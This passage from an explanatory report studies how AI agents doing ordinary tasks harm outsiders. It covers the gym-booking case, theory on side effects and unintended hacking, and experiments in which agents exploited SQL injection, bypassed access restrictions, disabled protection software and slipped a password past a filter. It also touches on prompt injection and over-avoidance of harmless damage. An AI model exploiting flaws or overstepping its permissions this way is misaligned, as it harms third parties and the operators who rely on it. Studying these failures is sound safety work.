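# AI Agents as the Cause of Harm to Third Parties

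## What it means for an agent to harm a third party

On 10 August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant asked to book gym classes for its Australian user had changed records in the gym's booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. The next day, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, published advice on the incident. An AI agent of this kind is a language model with a goal and a set of tools, such as a browser, a way to run code or an account login, which it uses to act over many steps. While a chatbot returns text for its user to act on, an agent sends requests, reads the replies and chooses the next step itself, and the person who set the goal may see none of this until it is over. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from the United States,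 Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-authored, lists the pursuit of "underspecified objectives" among the features that distinguish agents, meaning that people set a goal without specifying how to reach it.

### The parties

The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its tasks and permissions, which could be a firm with thousands of agents or one man trying to book a morning class. A service is a website, programming interface (a way for software to exchange data and instructions) or computer system that the agent uses and the operator doesn't own. The service's other customers share its capacity and records with the agent, usually without knowing that the agent exists. A third party is anyone affected other than the developer and the operator, including the service's owner and its other customers.

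A service's owner is less exposed than its other customers, because the owner normally has some dealings with the operator, such as a membership or terms of use, and can close an account. The other customers have no dealings with the operator. The developer's role can also be split between two parties. For the gym case, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists the alleged developers as Anthropic, which trained the model, and the programmer of OpenClaw, the software through which the model acted.

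In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on people outside an arrangement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to an agent that reorders supplies based on a misleading web page. The order changes the vendor's books, a rival's revenue and a manufacturer's cash, though none of these parties took part in delegating the ordering to the agent.

### Four situations

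When an agent does damage, it helps to ask who wanted the damage and who suffered it. News reports tend to group all such cases together.

An attacker can hijack an agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker plants text in a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and the agent reads it and follows it as though the operator had written it. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) cites the assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging program. In August 2024, the security firm PromptArmor disclosed that injected text could make that assistant reveal private access tokens.

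A criminal can use an agent to cause harm deliberately, with the agent doing as instructed. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into several Mexican government bodies.

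An agent can harm its own operator, which Zhang and Jiang call owner-harm. They divide it into eight categories, from leaked passwords to consequential actions that no human confirmed. In one of their cases, from March 2026, an agent at Meta posted to an internal forum without authorization and exposed the company's operational data for two hours.

Finally, an agent can harm an outsider while doing a legitimate task, with no attacker involved. Everything that follows is about this case, which has had less attention than the others. Zhang and Jiang observe that all eleven categories of AgentHarm, a standard test set, involve an adversary who uses an agent to harm third parties. Their own work adds the operator as a victim. Neither approach covers harm to outsiders from a legitimate task.

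The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) separates adversarial attacks, models with deliberately planted backdoors, and "uncompromised models" whose behaviour still threatens security. The last category can include harm to third parties, but it is broader because it also covers damage to the operator's own systems. NIST also asks how operators manage an agent's interactions with web services and with people who are not using the agent.

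In practice, these situations overlap and can be hard to tell apart. A hijacked agent can harm its operator and a stranger at the same time. Requests from a criminal's agent and a careless customer's agent may look identical to the service receiving them, because the traffic does not show the operator's purpose.

### Where unintentional harm comes from

Chocron and colleagues offer the classification closest to this report's subject. They first divide harm by the operator's intent, calling it unintentional when the operator does not seek the harmful outcome. They add that this label does not determine how severe the harm is or whether the operator ultimately bears responsibility. Within unintentional harm, they sort failures by source.

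Agent-side failures include misreading goals, taking actions beyond the agent's competence, adopting harmful intermediate objectives, and pursuing a measurable proxy at the expense of the actual goal. In one example, a company tells an agent to reduce customer cancellations. Messages that make customers feel guilty lower the cancellation rate, so the agent escalates them into harassment.

Operator-side failures arise when the operator describes the task badly, configures the agent wrongly or gives it too much freedom. Chocron and colleagues mention unlimited retry loops and mandates as broad as "resolve all complaints".

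Environment-side failures occur when outside content redirects the agent through prompt injection or poisoned inputs. The paper names the external attacker as the proximate cause of these failures, although the operator's account remains responsible for the session.

The subject therefore covers agent-side and operator-side failures but not environment-side ones. The scheme is conceptual, its examples are mostly invented, and it includes no figures for how often each class of failure occurs.

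Its main distinction is also hard to apply. In Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*, Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues that much of what people call autonomy is an agent filling in blanks humans left. If he is right, a vague instruction and a bad intermediate step are often two descriptions of the same failure. In incidental exploitation, for example, an agent uses a security flaw as a step towards completing a task, without being asked to. One investigator could classify this as a harmful intermediate objective, and another as an operator's failure to set limits.

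The scheme also has no class for the service's own mistakes. A booking system that lets one member cancel another's place contributes to the damage, but it does not redirect the agent the way injected text does. Most disputes over blame in later cases involve an agent's choice of action, an operator's loose instruction and a flaw the service's owner had left in place.

### What counts as harm

In Zhang and Jiang's formal definition of owner-harm, *s*₀ is the state of the world before the agent acts, *s*′ is the state afterwards, and *U* measures how well off the owner is in each. Owner-harm occurs when *U*(*s*′) < *U*(*s*₀) and at least one of the agent's actions caused the change. The definition extends to third parties if *U* measures how well off an outsider is instead, but this raises two difficulties.

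*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes causal from counterfactual accounts of harm. On a causal account, a decision harms a person if it is a cause of the harm, while on a counterfactual account it harms her only if she would have been better off without it. Suppose two agents flood the same server in the same minute, and either flood alone would have brought it down. Neither agent made a difference on its own, so on the counterfactual account neither agent did harm, but on a causal account both can count as causes. This problem matters in practice because many agents can use the same service at once.

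Loss alone is also too broad a test, because someone who books the last place in a class leaves the next person worse off without wronging anyone. In the sense relevant here, an agent harms a third party when it leaves an outsider worse off through an action that the outsider or the service had not allowed. Unauthorized reading of data qualifies, since the owner loses control over who sees it, though the loss may be small.

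Permission, or authorization, can come from the operator, the service or the law, and these may conflict. In its statement on the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate stressed that the user had not explicitly approved the agent's actions. Even if he had approved them, the customer on the waiting list would have been no better off, because he had no right to give away her place.

The harm itself takes several forms:

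- Unauthorized reading. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent with a research task on public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, Live Science reports.
- Altered or deleted records. The gym agent entered bookings months beyond the system's normal limit, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*.
- Another customer displaced. The person whom that agent removed from the waiting list lost a place in the queue.
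- Overloaded servers. Chocron and colleagues imagine a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's interface and slows it for everyone else.
- Unwanted posts and messages. An agent with a faulty stopping condition can go on writing to people who never asked to hear from it.
- Deceived people. During a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Live Science reports, an agent created fake identities and tried to talk a volunteer software maintainer into accepting its changes.

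Security specialists usually sort damage into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three terms in the NIST notice. Unauthorized reading breaches confidentiality, altering records breaches integrity, and overloading servers breaches availability. The cases of the displaced customer and the deceived maintainer fit less well, because they lose an opportunity or a fair hearing. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework with its own list of real-world harms, comes closer to covering these cases with a category for unjust allocation of resources or opportunities.

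The scale of harm depends heavily on repetition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats expected harm as the product of four factors: the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and propagation, or how far an error spreads before someone stops it. The externality is that product summed over every party the action reaches. The agent in the book's example placed forty bad orders before anyone looked, whereas a clerk who misreads a page places one. Nobody has measured the four factors for agents in general use, so the formula helps organise the question but cannot yet produce an estimate.

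### Security terms

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example with a username and password. Authorization means "verifying that a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity", according to the NIST definition that opens OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, a guide for programmers from a non-profit security foundation. A gym member who logs in has proved who she is, but the software must separately check whether she may cancel a particular reservation.

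An access-control flaw is a fault in that second check that lets a user see or change what the owner meant to reserve for others. In the simplest case the check is missing, which MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses lists as missing authorization. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control first, so an agent that visits many websites is likely to come across it. The agent may need no special tools to use such a flaw. It can send a request from its operator's real account that the server processes as routine, which is one reason a successful request is poor evidence of permission.

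A credential is a secret, such as a password, key or token, that proves identity to a service. It is exposed when its owner leaves it where others can read it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn about keys and tokens that organisations never change, share among several agents or protect poorly. An agent that uses an exposed credential can log in as someone else and do whatever that person is allowed to do. This access is unauthorized even though every check works as designed.

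SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. SQL injection exploits a program that inserts a user's text into a query without separating it from the commands. The user may then be able to read or change records that the owner meant to protect.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can explain why a harmless goal should lead to damage under stated conditions, and it can help experimenters decide what to vary, but it cannot show how often those conditions hold.

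Controlled experiments can measure how often an agent causes harm in a chosen setting. Researchers build a practice service with a known flaw, give an agent an ordinary task, and repeat the run many times while varying one condition, such as whether the permitted route is open. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to the NIST notice, reports that the same agent, given the same task under identical conditions, frequently produces different outcomes, and that an agent therefore need not be misaligned to pose a threat. Because outcomes vary, a single run is almost worthless as an estimate. Researchers can estimate the rate from a thousand runs, but the estimate applies only to that model, task and flaw.

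One well-documented case report is enough to prove that a kind of harm happens outside the laboratory. It cannot show how often the harm happens, because errands that go well do not make the news. Multiple entries about the same event do not corroborate it. The gym case appears in the AI Incident Database, which repeatedly uses "reportedly" and "alleged", and in OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), whose summary is labelled as AI-generated. The Australian government's statement also starts from the ABC report. To confirm the case, an investigator needs the agent's records or the booking system's.

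Log reviews search stored records of agent activity for unauthorized actions. Unlike case reports, they can show how many incidents occurred in a given number of sessions. Their weakness is that different parties hold different records. According to Chocron and colleagues, the company that hosts the model sees the calls to the model and the account behind them but not what the agent did elsewhere, while the injured party sees the actions but not the account. Degioanni adds that an agent's own report of its conduct is no substitute for records from the system on which it acted. A review can therefore miss harm that left no trace in the logs it covered, so its count is safest to read as a minimum, provided that someone has checked the flagged cases.

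Courts test evidence from both sides and can order people to produce records they would not otherwise release. But each finding covers one dispute under one body of law. Zhang and Jiang cite a British Columbia tribunal's February 2024 decision on an Air Canada chatbot that had promised refund terms the airline never authorized. The tribunal decided who bore the cost of that promise and did not have to consider how often chatbots make such promises.

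## Theory: why a harmless task can lead to harm

### Side effects

Researchers were studying how a harmless task could cause damage well before language models could take actions such as making bookings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward depends only on moving the box. The paper argues that a goal covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, so a machine pursuing it may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. It calls such damage a negative side effect.

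A designer can take away points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in the room worth protecting, such as the walls and electrical sockets. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on change. The simplest version subtracts points for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, which would make the robot resist changes that other people make. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not a safe baseline for a robot carrying something heavy. They also considered penalising the robot's potential influence, measured in bits. On that measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) mentions another approach, in which agents stop at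 a good-enough result, based on the idea that extreme optimisation often causes the damage.

These penalties work poorly for an agent that books gym classes. Booking a free place and cancelling a stranger's place each change a database record, so a penalty on the amount of change would treat them alike. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the general difficulty when they described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, and added that there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. To tell the booking from the cancellation, an agent has to know whose place it is and who may give it up.

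The prediction has held up better than the penalties. In the Australian gym case, which Lu and Bengio recount in *AI Safety* (2026), the agent caused a lot of disruption for little gain. The cancellation moved the user only from fourth to third on the waiting list, and the agent could not undo it. The explanation needs some updating, however. The robot of 2016 had only a reward to guide it, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing before anyone gives it a task. It is therefore harder to explain the harm by saying that the agent didn't know people mind losing their place in a queue.

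### Hacking without intent

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), security technologist Bruce Schneier applied similar reasoning to systems of rules. He defined a hack as something that a system allows, that its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and that subverts the system's rules at the expense of some other part of the system. He distinguished an AI that someone instructs to hack from one that hacks inadvertently while pursuing another goal. The inadvertent kind worried him more because people might never discover the hack.

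Schneier's argument starts from the fact that people never state a goal completely. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to rule out buying a plantation or snatching a cup from a stranger, because people fill such gaps with context and goodwill. A machine that searches a wider range of solutions with less of that context will find some that people ruled out without saying so. Schneier's example was Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. The engineers knew they were cheating, but Schneier wrote that an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same design without any "conception of the box" it was thinking outside.

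Later events partly confirmed this. In *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), Schneier noted that the gym case was the kind of example he had been using as a hypothetical in talks. His forecast of where such hacks would appear was less accurate. He expected the ambiguity of most human systems to protect them in the near term, since an AI would need formal rules and clear feedback, and he named finance as the first place to look. A gym's waiting list depends partly on unwritten manners, but its software is formal and responds to every request, so an agent could try things and see what worked.

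The claim that an AI will not realise it is hacking now looks doubtful. Lu and Bengio quote an agent in an OpenAI security test which wrote that its plan was "outside intended scope", reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing the same, and carried on. The gym agent told its user that the booking interface did not check whether someone was authorized to cancel other people's reservations. Neither statement proves understanding in the human sense, but if an agent can describe a limit, lacking the concept of that limit does not explain its behaviour well.

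In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), Schneier again wrote that the model took the easier path because it did not understand the difference between solving a test and stealing its answers. Whether he is right affects the choice of remedy, because more context would help an agent that fails to see the harm but do little for one that sees it and gives it no weight.

### One decision in numbers

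Suppose that completing a task is worth 100 to the operator. The permitted route succeeds 5% of the time and takes effort valued at 1, so its expected value is 0.05 × 100 − 1 = 4. Exploiting a security flaw succeeds 90% of the time and takes effort valued at 2, so its expected value is 0.90 × 100 − 2 = 88. Exploiting the flaw also does 200 worth of harm to an outsider, whether or not the attempt succeeds. All the figures are invented and share one unit.

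An agent that counts only its operator's gain uses the flaw, because 88 is more than 4. If the agent also counts the outsider's loss at some weight *w*, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means treating it like the operator's own money, the flaw is worth 88 − 200*w*. This falls below 4, and the agent keeps to the permitted route, only when *w* exceeds 84/200, or 0.42. An agent that counts an outsider's loss at a third of its operator's would therefore still use the flaw, though it is neither malicious nor wholly indifferent to the outsider.

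In this calculation, if the permitted route succeeded more than 89% of the time, it would be worth more than 88, and even an agent with no regard for anyone else would use it every time. A test on a website where everything works therefore cannot distinguish that agent from a considerate one. The effort needed to find the flaw also affects the choice. If that effort amounted to 90 for a person, they would gain nothing from the flaw and would leave it alone, but an agent that can find it with little effort may use it even if the flaw is minor.

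An agent that weighs harm to an outsider may still act without the outsider's permission. If using the flaw made the outsider lose 80 instead of 200, even an agent with a weight of 1 would use it, since 88 − 80 = 8 is more than 4. The total gain would exceed the total loss, but the outsider would not have agreed to any of it. An agent that never acts without permission avoids this because it doesn't weigh the outsider's loss against the gain. However, it needs to know what it is allowed to do, which is often unclear.

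### Indifference and mistaken belief

An agent may instead care fully about outsiders but doubt that any are present. It might mistake a live booking system for a practice copy, or assume that a name on a waiting list is test data. Let *r* be the probability the agent assigns to the harm being real. With a weight of 1, using the flaw is worth 88 − 200*r*, and the agent uses it whenever *r* is below 0.42.

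The threshold and the damage are unchanged. When the sum includes both quantities, the agent keeps to the permitted route only if *w* × *r* exceeds 0.42.

| Agent | Weight on the outsider's loss | Chance it gives to real harm | Value of the flaw | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 100% | 88 | Flaw |
| Partly indifferent | 0.3 | 100% | 28 | Flaw |
| Doubtful | 1 | 30% | 28 | Flaw |
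| Considerate and fairly sure | 1 | 50% | −12 | Permitted route |
| Somewhat indifferent and somewhat doubtful | 0.6 | 60% | 16 | Flaw |

In the bottom row, a weight of 0.6 would be enough to prevent the harm if the agent were certain, and a belief of 60% would be enough if it cared fully, but together they give 0.36, which is too low. Two moderate faults can therefore cause harm that neither would cause alone, and an investigator who looks for a single cause may find each one too small to explain it.

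The doubtful agent and the indifferent agent need different remedies. The doubtful agent is helped by better information, such as a clear notice that a system is live, a way to check who owns it, or a rule that unverified systems count as real. Such a notice does nothing for the indifferent agent, because *r* drops out of the sum when *w* is zero. That agent needs training that changes *w*, or a control that blocks the action whatever the agent prefers. Extra concern for others does little for an agent that puts the chance of real harm at 10%, because it would have to count a stranger's loss at more than 4.2 times its operator's gain before it held back.

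*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of indifference to harm. It had language models act as managers and choose between an option that met a business target but harmed people and one that avoided the harm but did worse on the target. When asked directly, the models assessed harm much as people did, yet many chose the harmful option. GPT-4o avoided harming people in 44% of the scenarios and Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, in 7%. Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models recognized the harm but did not give enough priority to avoiding it. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harming people in 96% of scenarios, but it met its target only 13% of the time when the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects. A general aversion to harm can therefore keep a model from doing its job even when no one would be hurt. Newer models have since replaced all of these. The scenarios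 also state the harm outright, while an agent on a website usually has to work it out, so the test is unlikely to reveal harm that results from mistaken beliefs.

The two faults can make each other worse. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed break-ins during security tests largely to models mistaking real systems for simulated ones, but Anthropic later judged that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. If an agent's estimate of *r* drops whenever the truth would stop it from finishing, its goal is partly causing its doubt, and ordinary hints that a system is real may do little to raise the estimate.

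### How training can favour persistence

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Suppose the obvious route in a practice task is blocked and the model makes 100 attempts. It stops and reports the problem in 90 of them and looks for a way around it in the other ten, six of which complete the task. If the grader rewards only completion, only those six attempts are rewarded, and the model becomes more likely to look for a way around the next obstacle. The grader gives a successful attempt the same score whether it used a sensible alternative or a security flaw.

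Developers have good reason to reward persistence, since an agent that gives up at the first error message is little use. But a practice environment may never include a case where persistence hurts somebody. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* notes that negative side effects are often impossible by definition in such environments, because the robot cannot damage anything important. The same is true of a practice website with no real customers. In the terms of the worked decision, the model repeatedly encounters the 100 but never the 200.

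Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, summarized this account in Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. He said the model in that case was not malicious and was "just doing what it was optimized to do".

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it explains particular incidents is mixed. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning in its own models and found no single cause. Examples appeared in reinforcement learning runs. If the tasks directly rewarded this reasoning, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, but it did not. Adding practice environments designed to teach better conduct lowered the rate, so training can reduce the biased reasoning, although nobody has established that training caused it.

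### Why "do not hack" leaves gaps

Adding "do not hack" to an agent's instructions settles the extreme cases but leaves many others open. An app may refuse a booking that its underlying interface accepts. A website may have a page that no menu links to, or a supplier may have printed a default password in a public manual. A website that allows one free trial per person may let the same person open two accounts. Reasonable people would disagree about whether taking advantage of each one counts as hacking, and an agent that encounters them has to decide within seconds.

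The phrase also does not specify whose permission counts. Lu and Bengio point out that the gym agent could call operations that the normal booking screen did not offer. The agent plainly hacked if "hacking" means doing what the service's owner would have refused, but not if it means getting past a barrier, because the agent met none. Schneier drew a similar distinction in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). After reading the instructions for a British government security test, he judged that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them.

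Operators can add an exception after each incident, for instance that stealing the answers to a test does not count as passing it, but each exception rules out only a method that somebody has already seen. They can instead list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. This suits a job on one company's own server, but it suits an errand such as finding a cheap flight much less well, because the agent is useful for visiting sites that nobody listed in advance. A list may also permit a service without limiting what the agent may do there, and any sensible list would have included the gym's booking system.

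Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, point out that a filter for bad instructions does not help when the instructions were fine. They propose that developers measure the gap between what an agent does and what a person meant, which they call the genie coefficient. This measure would be useful, but it takes the operator's intentions as the standard, and an operator who badly wants a place in a class may be content with how he got it. A measure of harm to third parties would also have to account for what the service and its other customers had allowed.

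### The economist's account

The decision in the worked example also involves an externality. Using the flaw gives the operator 88 and costs the outsider 200, a combined loss of 112, while the permitted route would have produced a small gain of 4. The operator chooses the worse outcome because someone else bears the cost of 200. The outsider would pay up to 200 to prevent the harm, and the operator would agree not to use the flaw for anything above 84, so the two could bargain, but neither knows that the other exists until the damage is done.

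*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats delegation as a principal–agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests rather than their own. Solving that problem would not be enough to prevent harm to third parties, because an agent could serve its operator perfectly and still impose the full 200 on a stranger.

Liability makes the operator pay for the harm. If the operator expects to pay 200 every time, the flaw is worth −112 and there is reason to keep the agent away from it. But the injured party must first identify the operator. If that happens with probability *q* and the operator then pays exactly the loss, the flaw is worth 88 − 200*q*, and liability deters only when *q* is above 0.42. If victims can trace only one case in ten, damages would have to exceed 840 to deter, more than four times the actual loss. A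 law with excellent rules on who pays can therefore deter very little if victims cannot tell from the traffic whose agent sent it.

Liability also changes what an agent does only if the operator or developer responds to it, by retraining the agent, narrowing its permissions or choosing another product. Arguably, whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply should bear the cost. If the service's owner could add the missing check for 5, that would be the cheapest precaution. But freeing the operator from all liability would leave the displaced customer with the loss, even though she could not have added the check.

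Regulation sets requirements before any harm occurs, such as keeping records of an agent's actions or asking a human to approve certain steps. It is better suited to small losses spread across many people. If the 200 fell on a thousand customers at 0.20 each, none of them would sue, but a regulator could still act on the total. The regulator would have to know which precautions work, and choosing badly could burden careful operators without stopping careless ones. Penalties for misconduct also require linking an agent's conduct to a company or person, though requiring approval before release can prevent some harm without that link.

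### Do language models weigh things up at all?

All these calculations assume an agent with stable preferences that picks the option with the higher value. A language model may not be such an agent, since it produces text one piece at a time and its behavior varies between identical runs. If its choices follow no stable weights, the figure of 0.42 doesn't apply to it.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested something close to this assumption on an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For many pairs of goals, they asked the model which would be worse to lose, and for many pairs of harms, which would be more severe. They then fitted a single scale to each set of answers. The scales matched 99% of the model's goal comparisons and 98% of its harm comparisons. Next, they had the model choose between doing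 a harm and losing a goal, and measured its preference by the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

If the model weighs the goal against the harm, its leaning towards harm should be roughly a sum. A more important goal should raise it by the same amount whatever the harm is, and a more severe harm should lower it by the same amount whatever the goal is. This rule explained over half of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had not used to fit it. *ManagerBench* provides similar evidence, since every model in it became more careful as the share of people harmed rose. Several also chose harm more often when the benefit grew, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 barely responded to the benefit. So the models behave somewhat as if they were weighing goals against harms, but the sum leaves much of the variation unexplained.

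The weights also change with how the situation is presented. When Jaipersaud and Creager wrapped the same conflict in a fictional story, the model leaned more towards refusal, although the order of the conflicts from most to least risky stayed largely the same. Having the model act through a tool instead of answering in prose raised the rate of harmful actions. In Anthropic's replays of one incident, a reminder of the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest thing the model had read, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This timing would not matter to an agent with fixed preferences. The threshold therefore can't predict what a particular agent will do in a particular case, but it does show that flaws become more tempting as the permitted route gets worse and less tempting as the visible harm grows.

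Jaipersaud and Creager also found a reason to distrust low rates of harm in tests. When the model had to discover the conflict by searching a simulated mailbox, it did harm less often, mostly because it never reached the decision, not because it refused. The rate of harm is the chance of reaching the decision multiplied by the chance of then choosing harm. Suppose an agent reaches the decision 20% of the time and chooses harm in half of those cases. Its rate of harm is 10%. A more capable agent with the same preferences that reaches the decision 80% of the time has a rate of 40%. The same multiplication applies to current agents, but the experiment's numbers may not, because it tested one fairly old model on choices that allowed no compromise.

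A rival explanation involves no weighing. Lu and Bengio suggest that models may pick up human drives from the writing they learn to imitate, which could explain misconduct that doesn't serve the user's goal. Much writing about security flaws describes finding one and trying it out, and the gym agent described the cancellation as a test of what it could do. If this explanation is right, an agent might probe a flaw even when the permitted route works, whereas the agent in the worked decision would have no reason to. An experimenter can compare the two explanations by leaving the permitted route open and counting how often the agent uses the flaw anyway.

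## Controlled experiments: ordinary tasks in systems with flaws

Giving an agent the same task twice, first with a permitted way to finish it and then without one, would show whether the agent uses a security flaw only when it has no other option. Most published experiments ran only one version, and they used different models and flaws, so some of the most useful comparisons are between studies.

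### Errands with no permitted route

The experiment closest to the gym case appeared in a 2026 blog post, "Claude Tried to Hack 30 Companies. Nobody Asked It To." Its code and data, Truffle Security's *LLM Safety Tests*, include 30 mock websites named after firms such as Amazon, Boeing and Walmart. The agent had an innocent request to find a particular article and a single tool, which fetched web pages. The page that should have led to the article always returned an error that revealed the database query behind the page. Truffle, a security company, had planted the same SQL injection flaw in every site and marked the article as hidden in the database, so the agent could get it only by exploiting the flaw.

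Each hidden article contained an invented document number, and a run counted as exploitation if that number appeared in the agent's answer. An agent was unlikely to guess the number, so false positives should be rare. But the count misses runs in which the agent tried to exploit the flaw and failed, or read the article and left the number out of its answer. It is therefore a minimum for the number of runs in which an agent attempted exploitation.

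Truffle ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 thirty times each on every site, for 900 runs per model and 1,800 in all. The dataset's description gives no exploitation rate. Some second-hand accounts give a figure of 70% for Opus. One of them, *Protect Your Website*, a post on the freelancer network Contra, applies it to all 1,800 runs, which can't be right because Opus made only half of them. If Opus exploited the flaw in 70% of its own runs, the rate for the two models together could be anywhere from 35% to 85%, depending on Sonnet. Until someone recounts the raw records, it is safer to rely on Truffle's own summary, quoted in the same post, which says that agents found and exploited the flaw although no prompt mentioned hacking.

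The experiment is also less varied than its number of runs makes it look. The 30 sites share one flaw and one kind of task, and the runs on a single site share everything. With 900 independent runs, a rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If all the runs on a site came out the same way, however, the experiment would contain only 30 observations per model, and the margin would be about 16 points. Neither margin applies to other kinds of flaw. Truffle built a separate tool for those, such as passwords left in a program's code, and it also works with OpenAI and Google models.

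The agents had no permitted way to succeed, but they could have stopped and told the user that the page was broken, so exploitation was still a choice. In the previous section's worked decision, the permitted route succeeded 5% of the time, and the agent kept to it if it gave the outsider's loss a weight above 0.42. If the route never works and the agent can give up without penalty, that threshold becomes 0.44, so closing the route completely adds little temptation. A route that works would reduce the temptation much more, but Truffle's 30 sites do not test this. They also do not include a version with an uninformative error message, which would show how much the leaked query had prompted the agents.

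Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for AI developers, set up similar obstacles inside a simulated company called MegaCorp. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, which Irregular published in March 2026, describes three scenarios. In the first, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a document the agents' account was not authorized to open. A lead agent passed the job to an analyst agent, which reported that it lacked access. The lead agent had been instructed not to take no for an answer, so it demanded another attempt, and the analyst eventually got past the restriction and returned the information. In the second, an agent in charge of backups turned off a server's protection software and saved malware on it. In the third, two agents that wrote and reviewed social media posts got a password past a filter meant to stop such leaks.

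Irregular names four factors that appear to contribute: tools that allow almost any action, instructions that stress urgency and success, error messages that prompt investigation, and agents that push each other to continue. These are reasonable hypotheses, but the firm reports no runs in which it removed one factor and kept the rest. The scenarios therefore can't show how much each one matters, or whether the analyst would have stopped if the lead agent had accepted its first answer.

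The firm's summary also makes the behaviour sound more common than the details support, saying that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs". The full version of Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* gives no rates, but it says that the backup agent was likely to refuse once the protection software had stopped the download, and that the two writing agents refused in most runs.

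### Who wanted the harm and who suffered it

Irregular's second and third scenarios began with a malicious request. An attacker who had reached the company's messaging system asked for the download, and the person who asked for the post wanted the password published and falsely claimed that management had approved. The agents chose how to get past the defences, but the outcome was what the requester wanted. Only the first scenario involved an ordinary question with no attacker behind it.

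In all three, the victim was MegaCorp, the agents' own operator. An agent that bypasses its employer's access restrictions would not necessarily bypass a stranger's. It might assume that its employer would approve of whatever got the job done, and it has much less reason to assume that about the owner of somebody else's website. On the other hand, a stranger's website has nobody to tell the agent that a page is confidential. The MegaCorp results support the idea that pressure to succeed can lead an agent to treat an access restriction as a problem to be solved, but they do not provide an estimate of harm to outsiders.

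An earlier set of tests did involve outsiders, but the operator asked for the harm. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) tested five browser agents on twenty common kinds of abuse, such as resetting another person's password or trying out lists of credit card numbers. The firm's results add up to 81 completed cases out of the 89 that applied to the agents. Claude Computer Use and Manus AI completed all 18 of theirs, and the only two outright refusals came from Perplexity's browser, Comet. When an agent failed, it was usually because it lacked some technical feature.

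hCaptcha's tests mostly measure whether an agent helps a customer who wants to abuse a website. The report does contain one case of an agent going further than its user had asked, in which Comet used SQL injection on its own initiative. Even there, the tester had asked for hidden data, so only the method was the agent's idea. The products are also a year old, and the results are best read as a record of how few safeguards browser agents had in October 2025.

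Truffle's experiment therefore comes closest to showing an agent harm a third party while doing a legitimate task. The website belongs to someone other than the operator, the user asks for nothing improper, and the agent takes something that the owner had withheld. The only harm is unauthorized reading. The mock sites have no other customers who could lose a place in a queue or have a record changed, and the agent has no tool designed for booking or cancelling anything.

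All three firms are in the security business and benefit from frightening results. hCaptcha's report ends by recommending the company's own detection product as the safest way to deal with agents. A commercial interest doesn't make a result wrong, but it makes independent checking more important. Truffle published the code for its sites and a record of every request the agents made, so an independent researcher could recount the exploits. Irregular published its prompts and selected conversations but didn't say how many runs it had made. hCaptcha published a table and short extracts from its testers' notes. The table's categories overlap, since hCaptcha credits Claude with completing every case but also lists three in which a feature was missing.

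### When the permitted route works

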